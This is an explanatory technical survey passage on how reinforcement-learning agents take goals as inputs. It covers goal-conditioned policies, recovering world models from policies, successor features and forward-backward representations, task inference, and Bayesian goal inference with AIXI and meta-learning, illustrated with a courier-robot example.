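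Contrastive methods train an agent to score how well each combination of a state and an action matches a possible goal. Training raises the score if the agent reached that goal later in the same trajectory, and lowers it for goals picked at random. Nobody has to write a reward function, because the recorded trajectory shows which states the agent reached. The drawback, according to Matthews and colleagues, is that these methods assume each state corresponds to a single goal. A goal such as washing the dishes breaks this assumption, because many states of a kitchen would satisfy it, and any of them might also satisfy other goals.

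No method is best at every task. *World-Model Policy Arbiter for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) compares six standard methods on 18 datasets from OGBench, a benchmark in which agents learn from recorded trajectories without acting in the environment. The contrastive method got a simulated four-legged robot to its goal in 86% of attempts in a large maze, but it averaged only 15% over all 18 datasets, most of which involve moving objects or solving puzzles. A goal-conditioned form of Q-learning had the highest average, 39%, but succeeded in only 37% of attempts in the maze.

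Matthews and colleagues recently returned to Kaelbling's idea of learning about every goal from every step. HER usually replays a step with only a few extra goals because each one adds computation. They avoid this with a network that takes only the observation as input and outputs a grid of Q values, with a row for each goal and a column for each action. One pass through the network updates every row. To pursue a goal, the agent reads that goal's row, so retargeting means reading a different row. In Craftax, learning about 512 goals this way was only 34% slower than learning about one goal at a time. Replaying every step separately for all 512 goals would have been 264 times slower than the new method.

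The new network made progress on hard goals, such as making advanced tools, that agents trained by older methods rarely achieved, but it did worse than they did on some easy goals. Matthews and colleagues think this is because it has to prepare answers for all 512 goals at once, while a network that receives the goal as an input can devote all its computation to that goal. They got the best results by training both kinds of network on the same experience, so that the all-goals network could guide the goal-input network until the latter had learned the goal itself. In a simpler version of the game with 136 goals, an ordinary agent that learned only from the goals it was given did nearly as well.

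Quan and colleagues combine existing policies using a world model, a learned model that predicts how the environment will respond to actions. They take the six trained policies from their comparison, leave their weights unchanged, and give them all the same goal. The system simulates each policy for a few steps in the world model and scores the states it would reach. It then runs the best-scoring policy for a short time and repeats. This raised the average success rate to 58%, compared with 44% for the best single policy on each dataset. On tasks with two cubes, the rate rose from 36% to 69%, because one policy was good at moving the gripper between cubes and another at grasping them. On one of the two datasets with three cubes, it fell from 5% to 1%. Changing one vector retargets the system, as it does a single policy, but each step takes 3 to 4 milliseconds more computation.

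### Goals the agent has not practised

A goal input would be much less useful if it worked only for goals from training. Schaul and colleagues found that a UVFA works well for new goals that lie among the training goals, but less well for goals in a new part of the goal space. They trained a UVFA on goals in three rooms of a four-room world and tested it on goals in the fourth. On a scale where acting at random scores 0% and the best possible policy scores 100%, the resulting behaviour scored 24%, give or take 8 points.

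Even this result depended on favourable conditions. The UVFA represented goals in the same way as states, and its training had included states in the fourth room, though never as goals. Some of what it had learned about those states could therefore carry over when they were used as goals.

When an agent cannot reach an unseen goal immediately, its earlier training can still reduce the retraining it needs. In another of their grid worlds, Schaul and colleagues trained a UVFA further on goals that it had not practised. It performed well after about 1,000 samples, while a UVFA trained from scratch needed about 100,000.

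The format of the goal input also limits which goals an agent can accept. The all-goals network has a fixed list of rows, so it cannot accept a goal outside that list. For mazes, where a target can be any point, Matthews and colleagues divided the floor into a grid and used the grid point nearest the target, but they say this would not scale to goals with many dimensions. A robot arm whose goal input takes three coordinates can be told to move a box to a new position, but not to move it slowly. An agent that takes a whole reward function as its input could accept many more kinds of goal.

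### Why a general agent must contain a world model

An agent can be trained to follow goals without being given a model of its environment or designed to learn one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if such an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, anyone who can query its policy can recover a world model from it. This model is an estimate of the probability P(s' | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s'.

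The assumed environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent sees the full state, the transition probabilities do not change over time, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent is a goal-conditioned policy that never acts at random. A goal can require something to happen now, at the next step, or eventually. It can also be a sequence of such requirements, or a set of alternative sequences of which the agent needs to complete only one. The depth of a goal is the number of requirements in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

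The proof uses goals that force the agent to choose between two bets. Suppose the lift in the courier's building comes 80% of the time when the robot calls it. Someone who doesn't know this figure could give the robot this goal: either turn left, then call the lift ten times and have it come at most k times, or turn right, then call it ten times and have it come more than k times. The robot cannot influence the lift, so its best option is to pick the more likely alternative.

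With k = 7, the lift has a 68% chance of coming more than seven times, so a good robot turns right. With k = 8, it has a 62% chance of coming at most eight times, so the robot turns left. The change between 7 and 8 shows that the lift comes about eight times in ten. The questioner never has to watch the lift, because the robot's first turn under each goal is enough. Repeating this for every state and action gives a model of the whole environment. The error in each probability is at most:

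$$\left|\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(s' \mid s,a)\,(1 - P(s' \mid s,a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If the true probability is 0.8, the goal depth is 101 and the agent does at least 90% as well as possible, the error is at most about 0.06. Halving this bound requires goals about four times as deep.

An agent with one objective need not contain such a model. Suppose the lift is the quickest way to room 803 whether it comes 60% or 90% of the time. A robot that only ever goes to 803 will take the lift in either case, so nobody can tell from its policy which figure is right. The robot might still have a model, if its designers built it to plan, but its success does not prove that it does. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve on its next step, its policy does not determine any useful bounds on the probabilities.

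The theorem shows that the policy contains the information, but not whether the agent uses it to plan. Its assumptions are also demanding. In the main experiment, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them. The researchers could still recover an accurate model from these agents. The model's average error was lower when the agent could handle deeper goals well on average, and it fell with depth at about the rate that the formula suggests.

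*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The result also holds for agents that sometimes act at random, provided δ is below one half, and for environments that the agent sees only in part. The paper also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough, whereas the bet about the lift, written out in full, is a choice among 1,024 sequences, one for each possible pattern of ten calls.

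### Recovering a model from Q values

The theorem does not cover the keypad robot. Reaching a single room is a goal of depth 1, and at that depth the theorem gives no useful bound. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, study agents with simple goals of this sort and use more information about them. They assume access to the agent's Q values and reward functions as well as its policy. For each goal, these should satisfy:

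$$Q(s,a,g) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\left[r(s',g) + \gamma V(s',g)\right]$$

Normally an agent uses experience of the environment to find Q. Letcher and colleagues take Q as known and solve for P. Each goal gives one equation in the same unknown probabilities. Suppose an action leads to room A with probability p and otherwise to room B. If the term in brackets is 1 for A and 0.5 for B under some goal, and the Q value is 0.9, then p must be 0.8. If both rooms are equally far from the goal, the term is the same for both, and the equation holds for any p. A second goal, for which the term differs between the rooms, would then be needed to determine p.

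The number of goals needed to recover a model of the environment depends on how predictable the environment is. If each action's outcome is certain, one goal is enough for almost any reward function. If outcomes are random, as many goals as there are states are generally enough. Letcher and colleagues also prove that some random environments cannot be recovered from a single goal, even with the Q values for every policy and discount factor. In a small four-room world, they recovered nearly perfect models with one goal when movement was reliable, four when wind sometimes blew the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported.

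The models recovered from trained agents were sometimes more accurate than the theory guarantees. Letcher and colleagues trained an agent to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions. The agent's Q values were only roughly right, but the model they recovered from it was very accurate. When they repeated the experiment with networks of different depths and widths, agents that scored higher on the training goals also contained more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between score and model error. They have not tested the method on very large environments, and it does not cover environments that the agent can only partly observe.

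The arm's goal input accepted only positions, so it could not be used to request a particular rotation speed. But when Letcher and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside the recovered model, one of them reached a target speed almost as well as the best possible policy. This required no further trials in the environment, only the computation to extract the model and train a new policy. Moving the arm to one of its four practised positions required only a change of input.

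## Agents that take a whole reward function as an input

If the goal input accepts only target states, the dispatcher cannot ask the courier robot to keep moving at 2 metres per second or to avoid the stairs on its way. A reward function can express both requests by adding reward for every step at about the right speed and subtracting a little for every step on the stairs. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, point out that agents built to reach goal states cannot handle dense rewards, which are given at many steps instead of only when the agent reaches its goal.

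### Which goals a reward function can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves the theorem behind the example of the two junctions. The theorem also covers tasks stated as a ranking of policies or of trajectories, and it applies to some environments but not all. The informal version by Abel and Ho overstates the result by extending it to every finite environment. In an environment with one state and two actions, for example, a reward function can favour either action or neither, and these are the only possible tasks.

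One task in the 2021 paper is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid. The acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. A policy that moves left in the robot's starting row and up everywhere else is unacceptable, but a robot that follows it never leaves that row, so it collects the same rewards as a robot that always moves left. No reward function can rank one policy above the other. This failure seems harmless, because an observer couldn't tell the two robots apart. The failure at the junctions matters more, because the unacceptable policies there produce different routes.

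Inexpressible tasks are not rare, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no matching reward function, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient procedure that either finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. Some tasks have a suitable reward function in each of several environments, but no single function works in all of them.

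The five axioms that decide whether a Markov reward is enough, according to *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, concern preferences between histories and between gambles on histories:

- Completeness: of any two options, one is better or both are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of a third option does not change which is better.
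- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same event in front of two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1.

If u is the utility of a history and t·A means event t followed by future A, the fifth axiom amounts to:

$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

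The earlier event can weaken the preference but not reverse it. At the second junction, turning left is better after a left turn at the first junction and worse after a right turn, so no choice of γ(t) fits these preferences.

Goals that limit an average can violate independence. Suppose the dispatcher wants as many deliveries as possible, provided the robot uses the stairs at most once a day on average. Plan A makes 5 deliveries a day and uses the stairs once, while plan B makes 9 but exceeds the limit by using the stairs twice, so A is better. If the robot instead tosses a coin each morning and stays parked on heads, plan A averages 2.5 deliveries and half a use of the stairs, while plan B averages 4.5 deliveries and one use, which is within the limit. B is now better, so no Markov reward can express this goal. A reward function can impose a fixed penalty for each use of the stairs, but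 that is a different goal.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) studies rewards with several components, which would let the dispatcher keep deliveries and stairs separate. Such rewards can express more than a single number can, but *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* notes that they do so by giving up at least one of the axioms. Abel and Ho now treat Markov reward as one goal language among many. They consider temporal logic more expressive because it can state requirements about the order of events. Agents that accept reward functions as inputs rely on being able to build long-term values out of immediate rewards one step at a time, and Abel and Ho think this computational advantage has been much of the appeal of Markov reward.

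### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a way to store what will happen separately from how much it will pay, based on work by Peter Dayan in 1993. They describe each step by a short list of numbers, called features and written φ. They then assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights z:

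$$r(s) = z\cdot\phi(s) = z_1\phi_1(s) + z_2\phi_2(s) + \dots$$

The weights do not change from step to step, so they come out of the sum of future rewards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\, z\cdot\phi(s_{t+k+1})\right] = z\cdot \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\,\phi(s_{t+k+1})\right] = z\cdot\psi^\pi(s,a)$$

The vector ψ holds the successor features, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. Because ψ contains no information about reward, the agent can keep it when the rewards change and multiply it by a new z. An agent can learn ψ with ordinary reinforcement learning methods by treating each feature as a reward.

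The courier can serve as an example with two features. The first is 1 when the robot delivers a parcel and the second is 1 for each step on the stairs. The robot knows two routes. One takes it over the stairs for two steps and reaches the customer on the third. The other uses a ramp and arrives on the sixth step. With γ = 0.9, the stair route has ψ = (0.9², 1 + 0.9) = (0.81, 1.9), and the ramp route has ψ = (0.9⁵, 0) = (0.59, 0). The dispatcher can now set different weights:

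| Route | ψ | Value for z = (1, 0) | Value for z = (1, −0.2) | Value for z = (10, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs | (0.81, 1.9) | 0.81 | 0.43 | 6.2 |
| Ramp | (0.59, 0) | 0.59 | 0.59 | 5.9 |

If only delivery counts, the robot should take the stairs. With a penalty of 0.2 for each step on the stairs, the ramp is better. If the parcel is urgent and worth 10, the stairs are better even with a penalty of 1 per step. The robot can work out all of this without making more trips. Barreto and colleagues compare such changes to a factory whose production line stays the same while prices change.

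So far the robot can only evaluate the policies it already has. To get a new policy, Barreto and colleagues compute the Q values of every stored policy under the new weights, and in each state take the action with the highest Q value under any stored policy. They prove that the resulting policy does at least as well as the best stored policy if the Q values are exact. If the Q values are wrong by up to ε, the new policy can do worse than the best stored one by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 200ε when γ is 0.99. Neither result guarantees the best possible policy, and stored delivery routes may be little help when the robot is asked to patrol the stairs.

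*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some guarantee on performance is still possible when the new reward is not a weighted sum of the features.

### One family of policies for all rewards

A later approach replaces the library with a continuous family of policies, one for each z. The successor features take z as an additional input, and the policy chooses:

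$$\pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a\; z\cdot\psi(s,a,z)$$

The vector z now describes the reward function and selects the policy for it, which makes it a task embedding. If training were perfect, π_z would be optimal for the reward z describes, as long as that reward is a weighted sum of the features.

The features therefore matter a great deal, and a few good ones can cover many goals. Suppose the courier's 1,024 rooms formed a ring. The obvious set of features would have 1,024 entries, one to mark each room. Touati and colleagues point out that two are enough, the cosine and sine of the room's angle θ around the ring. For a target room at angle θ_g, setting z = (cos θ_g, sin θ_g) gives the reward:

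$$r = \cos\theta\cos\theta_g + \sin\theta\sin\theta_g = \cos(\theta - \theta_g)$$

This reward is highest in the target room and falls steadily on both sides of it, so the best policy is to go the shorter way round. Features that look sensible can also fail. In a maze, the x and y coordinates give the robot's exact position, but a weighted sum of them can only reward going further in some direction, so it cannot make a point in the middle the best place to be.

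Forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, avoid the need to choose features in advance. They start from the successor measure M, which for a finite environment is the expected discounted number of visits to each state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s. The value of a policy for any reward is then a sum over states:

$$Q_r^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^\pi(s,a,s')\, r(s')$$

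For the courier's building, M would have more than a million entries for each action and policy. The method approximates it by the product of two short vectors:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

Here ρ(s′) is how often s′ occurs in the training data. The forward vector F summarises where the agent will go from s under policy π_z, and the backward vector B describes s′ as a place to arrive. Putting this into the sum gives:

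$$Q_r(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)\cdot z_r, \qquad z_r = \sum_{s'}\rho(s')\,r(s')\,B(s') = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\rho}[\,r(s')\,B(s')\,]$$

The agent's policy depends on the reward function only through z_r. The agent sets z = z_r and takes the action with the highest F·z.

Training requires records of what followed each action, but no rewards or goals. The algorithm draws vectors z at random and adjusts F and B so that the visits predicted from a state match the visit on the next step plus γ times the visits predicted from there. This is harder than learning a one-step world model, because the networks have to summarise the long-term future under many policies, but the agent then doesn't have to plan when a request arrives. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) describes two other approaches, one that combines a general world model with planning and one that learns to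 encode reward functions by practising on randomly generated ones.

The linear limit also applies to forward-backward representations. If the vectors have d entries, the policies can be exactly optimal only for a d-dimensional family of rewards, and the agent must approximate any other reward. Designers can influence which rewards that family contains. For instance, if B receives only the agent's position, the agent can accept any reward that depends on position, but none that depend on speed.

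### How a request becomes a task embedding

Researchers call agents of this kind behavioural foundation models, because one round of pretraining prepares them for many sorts of request. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, convert three sorts into a z:

| Request | What the user supplies | Task embedding |
|---|---|---|
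| Reach a state | The state s | $z = B(s)$ |
| Maximise a reward | States s₁ … sₙ and the reward for each | $z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r(s_i)\,B(s_i)$ |
| Imitate a demonstration | The states s₁ … sₙ it passes through | $z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i B(s_i)$ |

All three are versions of the same average. Asking for a state is equivalent to giving a reward only in that state, and showing a demonstration is equivalent to giving the same reward for each state in it. Multiplying all the rewards by ten makes z ten times longer but leaves the best policy unchanged. The average over a demonstration ignores the order of its states, so it captures the direction of a movement only if the states record it, for example as velocities.

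With successor features, the usual method is least-squares regression, which picks the weights whose predicted rewards are closest to the real ones:

$$\hat z = \arg\min_z\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\left[(r(s) - z\cdot\phi(s))^2\right]$$

Forward-backward training normally keeps the entries of B uncorrelated and equal in size, and in that case the average and the regression give the same answer.

Because z is an average of rewards times B, the embedding for the sum of two reward functions is the sum of their embeddings. This lets a user combine goals before the agent chooses any behaviour. Abel and Ho use a rat to show why the order matters. On one occasion the rat wants a big cheese and a small blue one, and on another it wants the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two routes might send it straight to the big cheese, past both small ones. A rat that combined the goals first would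 plan a route to all three.

### From simple bodies to a humanoid

In an early broad test, Touati and colleagues compared eleven methods on 13 tasks, in a maze and with simulated walking and running bodies. They trained the agents on recorded movements without rewards, then specified each task with 10,000 reward-labelled states, except in the maze, where they supplied the goal directly. Forward-backward representations averaged 81% of the score of TD3, a standard algorithm trained separately for each task on the same recordings with rewards added. The best successor-feature method averaged 74%, and most of the others did well on some tasks and badly on others. The environments were small and deterministic.

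Tirinzoni and colleagues moved to a much harder body, a simulated human with 69 control inputs. An agent that explores such a body without guidance is unlikely to find many useful movements. They therefore gave it about 29 hours of motion-capture recordings of people and trained it to produce movements that a second network could not distinguish from the recorded ones. The resulting model is called Meta Motivo. They compared it, and a later version with about eleven times as many parameters, with the best specialised method for each test, trained separately on every reward, pose or motion:

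| Test | Base model | Larger model | Specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return on 45 reward functions | 152 | 180 | 250 |
| Success in reaching 50 chosen poses | 48% | 66% | 98% |
| Success in following motions left out of training | 83% | 84% | 94% |

On the reward functions, the base model achieved 61% of the specialised score and the larger model achieved 72%. Across all the tests, the base model averaged 73.4%. A goal-conditioned agent that accepted only poses reached 44% of them, about the same as the base model, so accepting a wider range of requests did not seem to make Meta Motivo worse at reaching target states.

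The returns probably exaggerate how much worse the pretrained model was in practice. Fifty people compared clips of it and TD3, and judged that the two completed the reward tasks about equally often. They found the pretrained model more human-like in 83% of the comparisons and TD3 more human-like in 4%. A reward for moving forward doesn't specify how to move, and the model had learned from the recordings to move as a person would. The same bias hurts performance when the requested movement is very different from those in the recordings. For example, the model struggled with movements on the ground. It also senses only its own body, so nobody can ask it to find a room or pick up a box.

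### When the agent receives the right reward and infers the wrong task

An agent with a good family of policies still picks the wrong one if its z is poor. In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) trace many failures to the regression step. Least squares minimises the total error over all states, so many unimportant states can outweigh a few important ones.

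A case with a single feature shows how badly this can go. Suppose the feature is 1 in each of 99 corridor states and −1 in the loading bay. The reward is 0.1 in the corridor and 1 in the bay, so the robot should go to the bay. The least-squares weight is:

$$\hat z = \frac{99(0.1)(1) + (1)(-1)}{100} = 0.089$$

The predicted reward is then 0.089 in the corridor and −0.089 in the bay, so the robot avoids the bay, even though the actual reward is highest there. Any negative z would have sent the robot to the bay, although the predicted rewards would have been less accurate overall.

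Tu and colleagues prove a bound on how much value such a mistake can cost. It is the product of two quantities, the largest error in the predicted reward and the difference between the states that the chosen policy visits and those that the best policy visits. The loss is zero if either quantity is zero, so a policy can be perfect even when the predicted rewards are wrong. Their method, BLS, therefore tries to get the ranking of states right as well as the rewards. It divides the labelled states into a high-reward set G and a low-reward set N, and then minimises:

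$$\log\sum_{s\in G} e^{-z\cdot\phi(s)} + \log\sum_{s\in N} e^{z\cdot\phi(s)} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[(z\cdot\phi(s) - \hat z\cdot\phi(s))^2\right]$$

The first term raises the lowest predicted rewards in G, and the second lowers the highest ones in N. The third keeps the answer close to the least-squares fit ẑ, and λ sets how close. In the loading bay example, the minimum is at a negative z when λ is below about 11.

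Tu and colleagues tested this on nine navigation and manipulation tasks from OGBench, without retraining any policies. Replacing least squares with BLS raised the average success rate from 40.8% to 44.8% with forward-backward representations, from 31.1% to 39.1% with HILP features, and from 32.6% to 45.3% with TD-JEPA features. HILP also allows a direct comparison with an agent that receives its goal explicitly, which succeeded in 37.7% of attempts. Least squares fell well short of that agent, while BLS did about as well on average. The explicit agent was still better at some manipulation tasks. On the humanoid, where rewards are dense, BLS improved performance on 42 of the 45 tasks.

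In one maze, lengthening the task embedding z from 50 entries to 500 cut the success rate of least squares from 74.3% to 9.2%, with the same number of labelled states. BLS succeeded about 80% to 88% of the time at every length tested. The extra optimisation takes about a second, but λ has to suit the task, with a small value for sparse rewards and a large one for dense rewards. Experiments support the assumption that a correct ranking leads to the right behaviour, but it has not been proved.

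Noise can also corrupt the inference. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) added random errors to the states that B received, and the agent misidentified its task.

A change in the environment causes a different problem, because z describes only the reward. Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, trained a forward-backward model on grid worlds whose walls and doors moved between episodes. The model averaged over the futures it had seen in different layouts, so its policy could be wrong for every layout. They added a network that infers the current dynamics from a short recording without rewards and passes the result to F. This addition gave up to twice the return of earlier methods, including in layouts not in the training data.

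### The cost of labelling states

A goal-conditioned policy can take a typed room number directly, but before an agent can use a reward function, someone or something must work out r(s) for each state in a sample so that the agent can average the results. Meta Motivo needed about 12 seconds to handle a new reward and complete a ten-second episode, with about 7 seconds for labelling states, 3 for computing z and 2 for running the policy. A planner with access to the exact simulator scored about 18% higher but took at least 30 minutes per episode. The labelling happens only once per task, so the time it takes matters less the longer the agent keeps the same goal.

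In these experiments a program calculated the rewards, so each label took almost no work to produce. If the reward were a person's opinion of how safe or polite a movement looks, producing 10,000 labels would take a lot of work. Touati and colleagues use "zero-shot" in its strict sense only when the user can supply the reward as an explicit function. When the agent gets only a sample of labelled states, they call the method few-shot.

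The sample also has to include the states that matter. Suppose the courier's reward is 1 in room 212 and 0 in the other 1,023 rooms. A random sample of 100 states has about a 9% chance of containing room 212. If the sample misses it, every label is 0, so z is 0 and the agent has learned nothing about its task. A sample of 10,000 would almost certainly include the room, and would contain it about ten times on average. Someone who already knows the room can skip the sampling and labelling and set z = B(212), but this doesn't work for a user who can recognise a good outcome without being able to describe it. The agent can also collect its own labels by acting in the environment, but then it has to search for its goal much as the second courier does.

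## Agents that work out the goal from reward

An agent that receives only a reward signal can treat each possible goal as a hypothesis and use the rewards as evidence for or against it. The standard method is Bayesian inference, in which the agent gives each hypothesis a probability and updates it as rewards arrive.

### One update over four rooms

Suppose the second courier robot knows that the right room is A, B, C or D, and starts with a probability of 0.25 for each. The door sensors are unreliable. The right room pays 1 on 80% of visits and 0 on the rest, while a wrong room pays 1 on 20% of visits. After a reward r, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each goal g:

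$$P(g \mid r) = \frac{P(r \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(r \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

The robot enters room A and receives 0:

| Goal | Probability before | Chance of 0 at room A | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

The products add up to 0.65, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Room A is now a quarter as likely as each of the others, but the robot has not ruled it out. If it then enters room B and receives 1, the same calculation gives 0.64 for B, 0.16 each for C and D, and 0.04 for A.

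The robot also has to choose where to go while it is still uncertain, and the most informative visit may not be the one with the highest immediate reward. Suppose the sensors are reliable again, the robot has not yet tried any of the four rooms, and it earns 0.3 for every trip it spends parked in the loading bay. Trying a room earns only 0.25 on average, so with one trip left the robot should park. With two trips left, parking twice earns 0.6, but trying a room first earns 0.75 on average. A quarter of the time the robot finds the right room at once and earns 1 on both trips. Otherwise three rooms remain, and its next guess is right a third of the time.

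A Bayes-optimal policy makes this trade-off as well as possible. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) describes how such a policy treats the agent's beliefs as part of the state, so its plans account for what each action would reveal. The policy tests a hypothesis only if the answer is likely to gain more reward in the time left than the test loses. Computing such a policy is feasible only for the smallest tasks.

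A common shortcut is posterior sampling, in which the agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Zintgraf and colleagues compared posterior sampling with Bayes-optimal behavior on a grid of 25 cells with a hidden goal. The Bayes-optimal agent searched the cells systematically, and from the second episode it did as well as an agent that knew the goal. The posterior sampling agent walked straight to one guessed cell after another, often recrossing cells it had already ruled out, and needed six episodes to reach the same performance.

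### AIXI after a change of reward

AIXI makes the same inference, treating every computable environment as a hypothesis. Genewein and colleagues explain in their report on superintelligence that an action can raise the reward AIXI expects later by reducing its uncertainty. AIXI therefore explores when that is worthwhile and stops once it is certain enough, with no separate incentive to explore.

That can be a problem if the rewards change afterwards. Suppose the reward for room 803 stays the same, but the dispatcher makes the reward for room 212 twice as large. A robot that always drives to 803 receives no surprising rewards, so it will never discover the change unless it thinks such changes are likely enough to check for them. Bayes-optimal agents can get stuck in this way even when the rewards don't change. *AIXIjs* (2017) states a theorem that, for any class of hypotheses as broad as AIXI's,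 there is some environment in which a Bayes-optimal policy never approaches the best possible performance. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes cases in which AIXI follows an inferior policy forever, as long as that policy yields enough reward, and suggests using a form of posterior sampling to add exploration.

If room 803 stops giving reward, AIXI does receive evidence, but it can explain that evidence only with programs in which the rule changes at some time. A program that rewards 803 until visit 10,000 and 212 afterwards fits the first 10,000 rewards exactly as well as a program that rewards 803 forever. The old rewards therefore do not count directly against the first program, but it starts with less weight because it must also encode the time of the change and the new rule, which makes it longer.

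A simple model shows how many surprising rewards are needed to overcome this. Suppose room 803 pays on 90% of visits under the old rule and on 10% after a change, and let h be the probability that the rule changes just before any given visit. The prior odds against a change at the next visit are (1 − h)/h. A reward of 0 is nine times as likely after a change as before it, so k zeros in a row multiply the odds in favour of a change by 9^k. A change becomes the likelier explanation when:

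$$9^k > \frac{1-h}{h}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad k > \frac{\log\frac{1-h}{h}}{\log 9}$$

The answer depends on what the agent assumes about h. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) describes the case where h is constant, so the time since the last change doesn't matter. If changes come once in 1,000 visits on average, the odds against a change on any given visit are 999 to 1, and four zeros are enough.

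An agent that does not know how often rules change has to estimate h from experience. If it starts with every value of h equally likely and then sees n visits without a change, its odds against a change at the next visit are n + 1 to 1. An agent that considers only fixed rules does far worse, because each zero cancels only one payment, so it needs about as many zeros as it has had payments before it abandons room 803.

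| Assumption about changes | Zeros needed after 1,000 paying visits | Zeros needed after 1,000,000 paying visits |
|---|---|---|
| One change per 1,000 visits on average | 4 | 4 |
| Rate unknown | 4 | 7 |
| The rule never changes | about 1,000 | about 1,000,000 |

AIXI behaves roughly like the agent with an unknown rate. Specifying one moment among the first n takes about log₂ n bits, and each bit halves a program's weight, so the odds against a change at that moment are about n to 1. A long history under the old rule slows AIXI down, but in this example a history 1,000 times longer adds only three zeros to those odds. Moments with a short description, such as visit 1,000,000 exactly, take fewer bits to specify, so AIXI would accept a change at one of them sooner. Once AIXI has concluded that the rule changed, it still has to find out which of the other 1,023 rooms now gives reward.

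The delay comes mostly from noise. With perfectly reliable sensors, a single 0 at room 803 would eliminate every program that always gives reward there. In some of the remaining programs that 0 is a one-off exception, but another visit or two would usually show whether it was.

*Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) proves a more general bound for AIXI-style agents whose environment switches. The total squared error in the agent's value estimates is at most a constant times log(1/w), where w is the product of the prior weights of the starting environment and of the new environment at each switch. Each switch therefore raises the bound, and raises it more when the new environment has a lower prior weight.

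Agents that a computer can run also use change-point models. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) combines posterior sampling with a change-point model of rewards that assumes a constant switching rate. The exact calculation uses more memory with each step because the agent must store a probability for each possible time since the last change.

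### Learning how to infer the task

Most trained agents do not have an explicit list of hypotheses. In ordinary deep reinforcement learning, changing the reward alters the agent's behaviour only through further training of its weights, which can take a lot of experience. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) notes that the best Atari agents of the time needed the equivalent of almost 40 days of continuous play to master a game, while a human tester had needed two hours. It attributes the difference largely to the agents' lack of a good prior, which forces them to relearn basic facts about the world for each game.

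Meta-reinforcement learning gives an agent such a prior by training it on many tasks, so that it learns how to identify a new one. The theory behind this is simplest for prediction. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023), each round of training picks a task τ with probability ψ(τ), generates a sequence from it, and adjusts a network to predict the next item. Over many rounds, the sequences x follow the mixture:

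$$\xi(x) = \sum_\tau \psi(\tau)\,\tau(x)$$

The best predictor for this mixture is a Bayesian one that uses ψ as its prior. A network that trains well enough should therefore behave as if it were doing Bayesian inference, without being programmed to. The network needs memory because the right prediction depends on what came before.

The researchers tested this on sequences of 0s and 1s in which the chance of a 1 changed at hidden points. A recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next, predicted about as well as the exact Bayesian algorithm and adjusted quickly after each change. The network only made predictions, so it never had to act or explore. But the result suggests that training can prepare a system for rule changes if the training tasks include them.

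RL² applied the same approach to agents. At each step, its recurrent network receives the observation, the previous action and the reward that followed. The network keeps its memory between episodes of the same task and loses it when a new task begins. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the weights slowly over many tasks. In a new task the weights stay fixed, and the agent adapts only through its memory. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training maximises the reward over several episodes together, so the network benefits from exploring early and using what it finds later.

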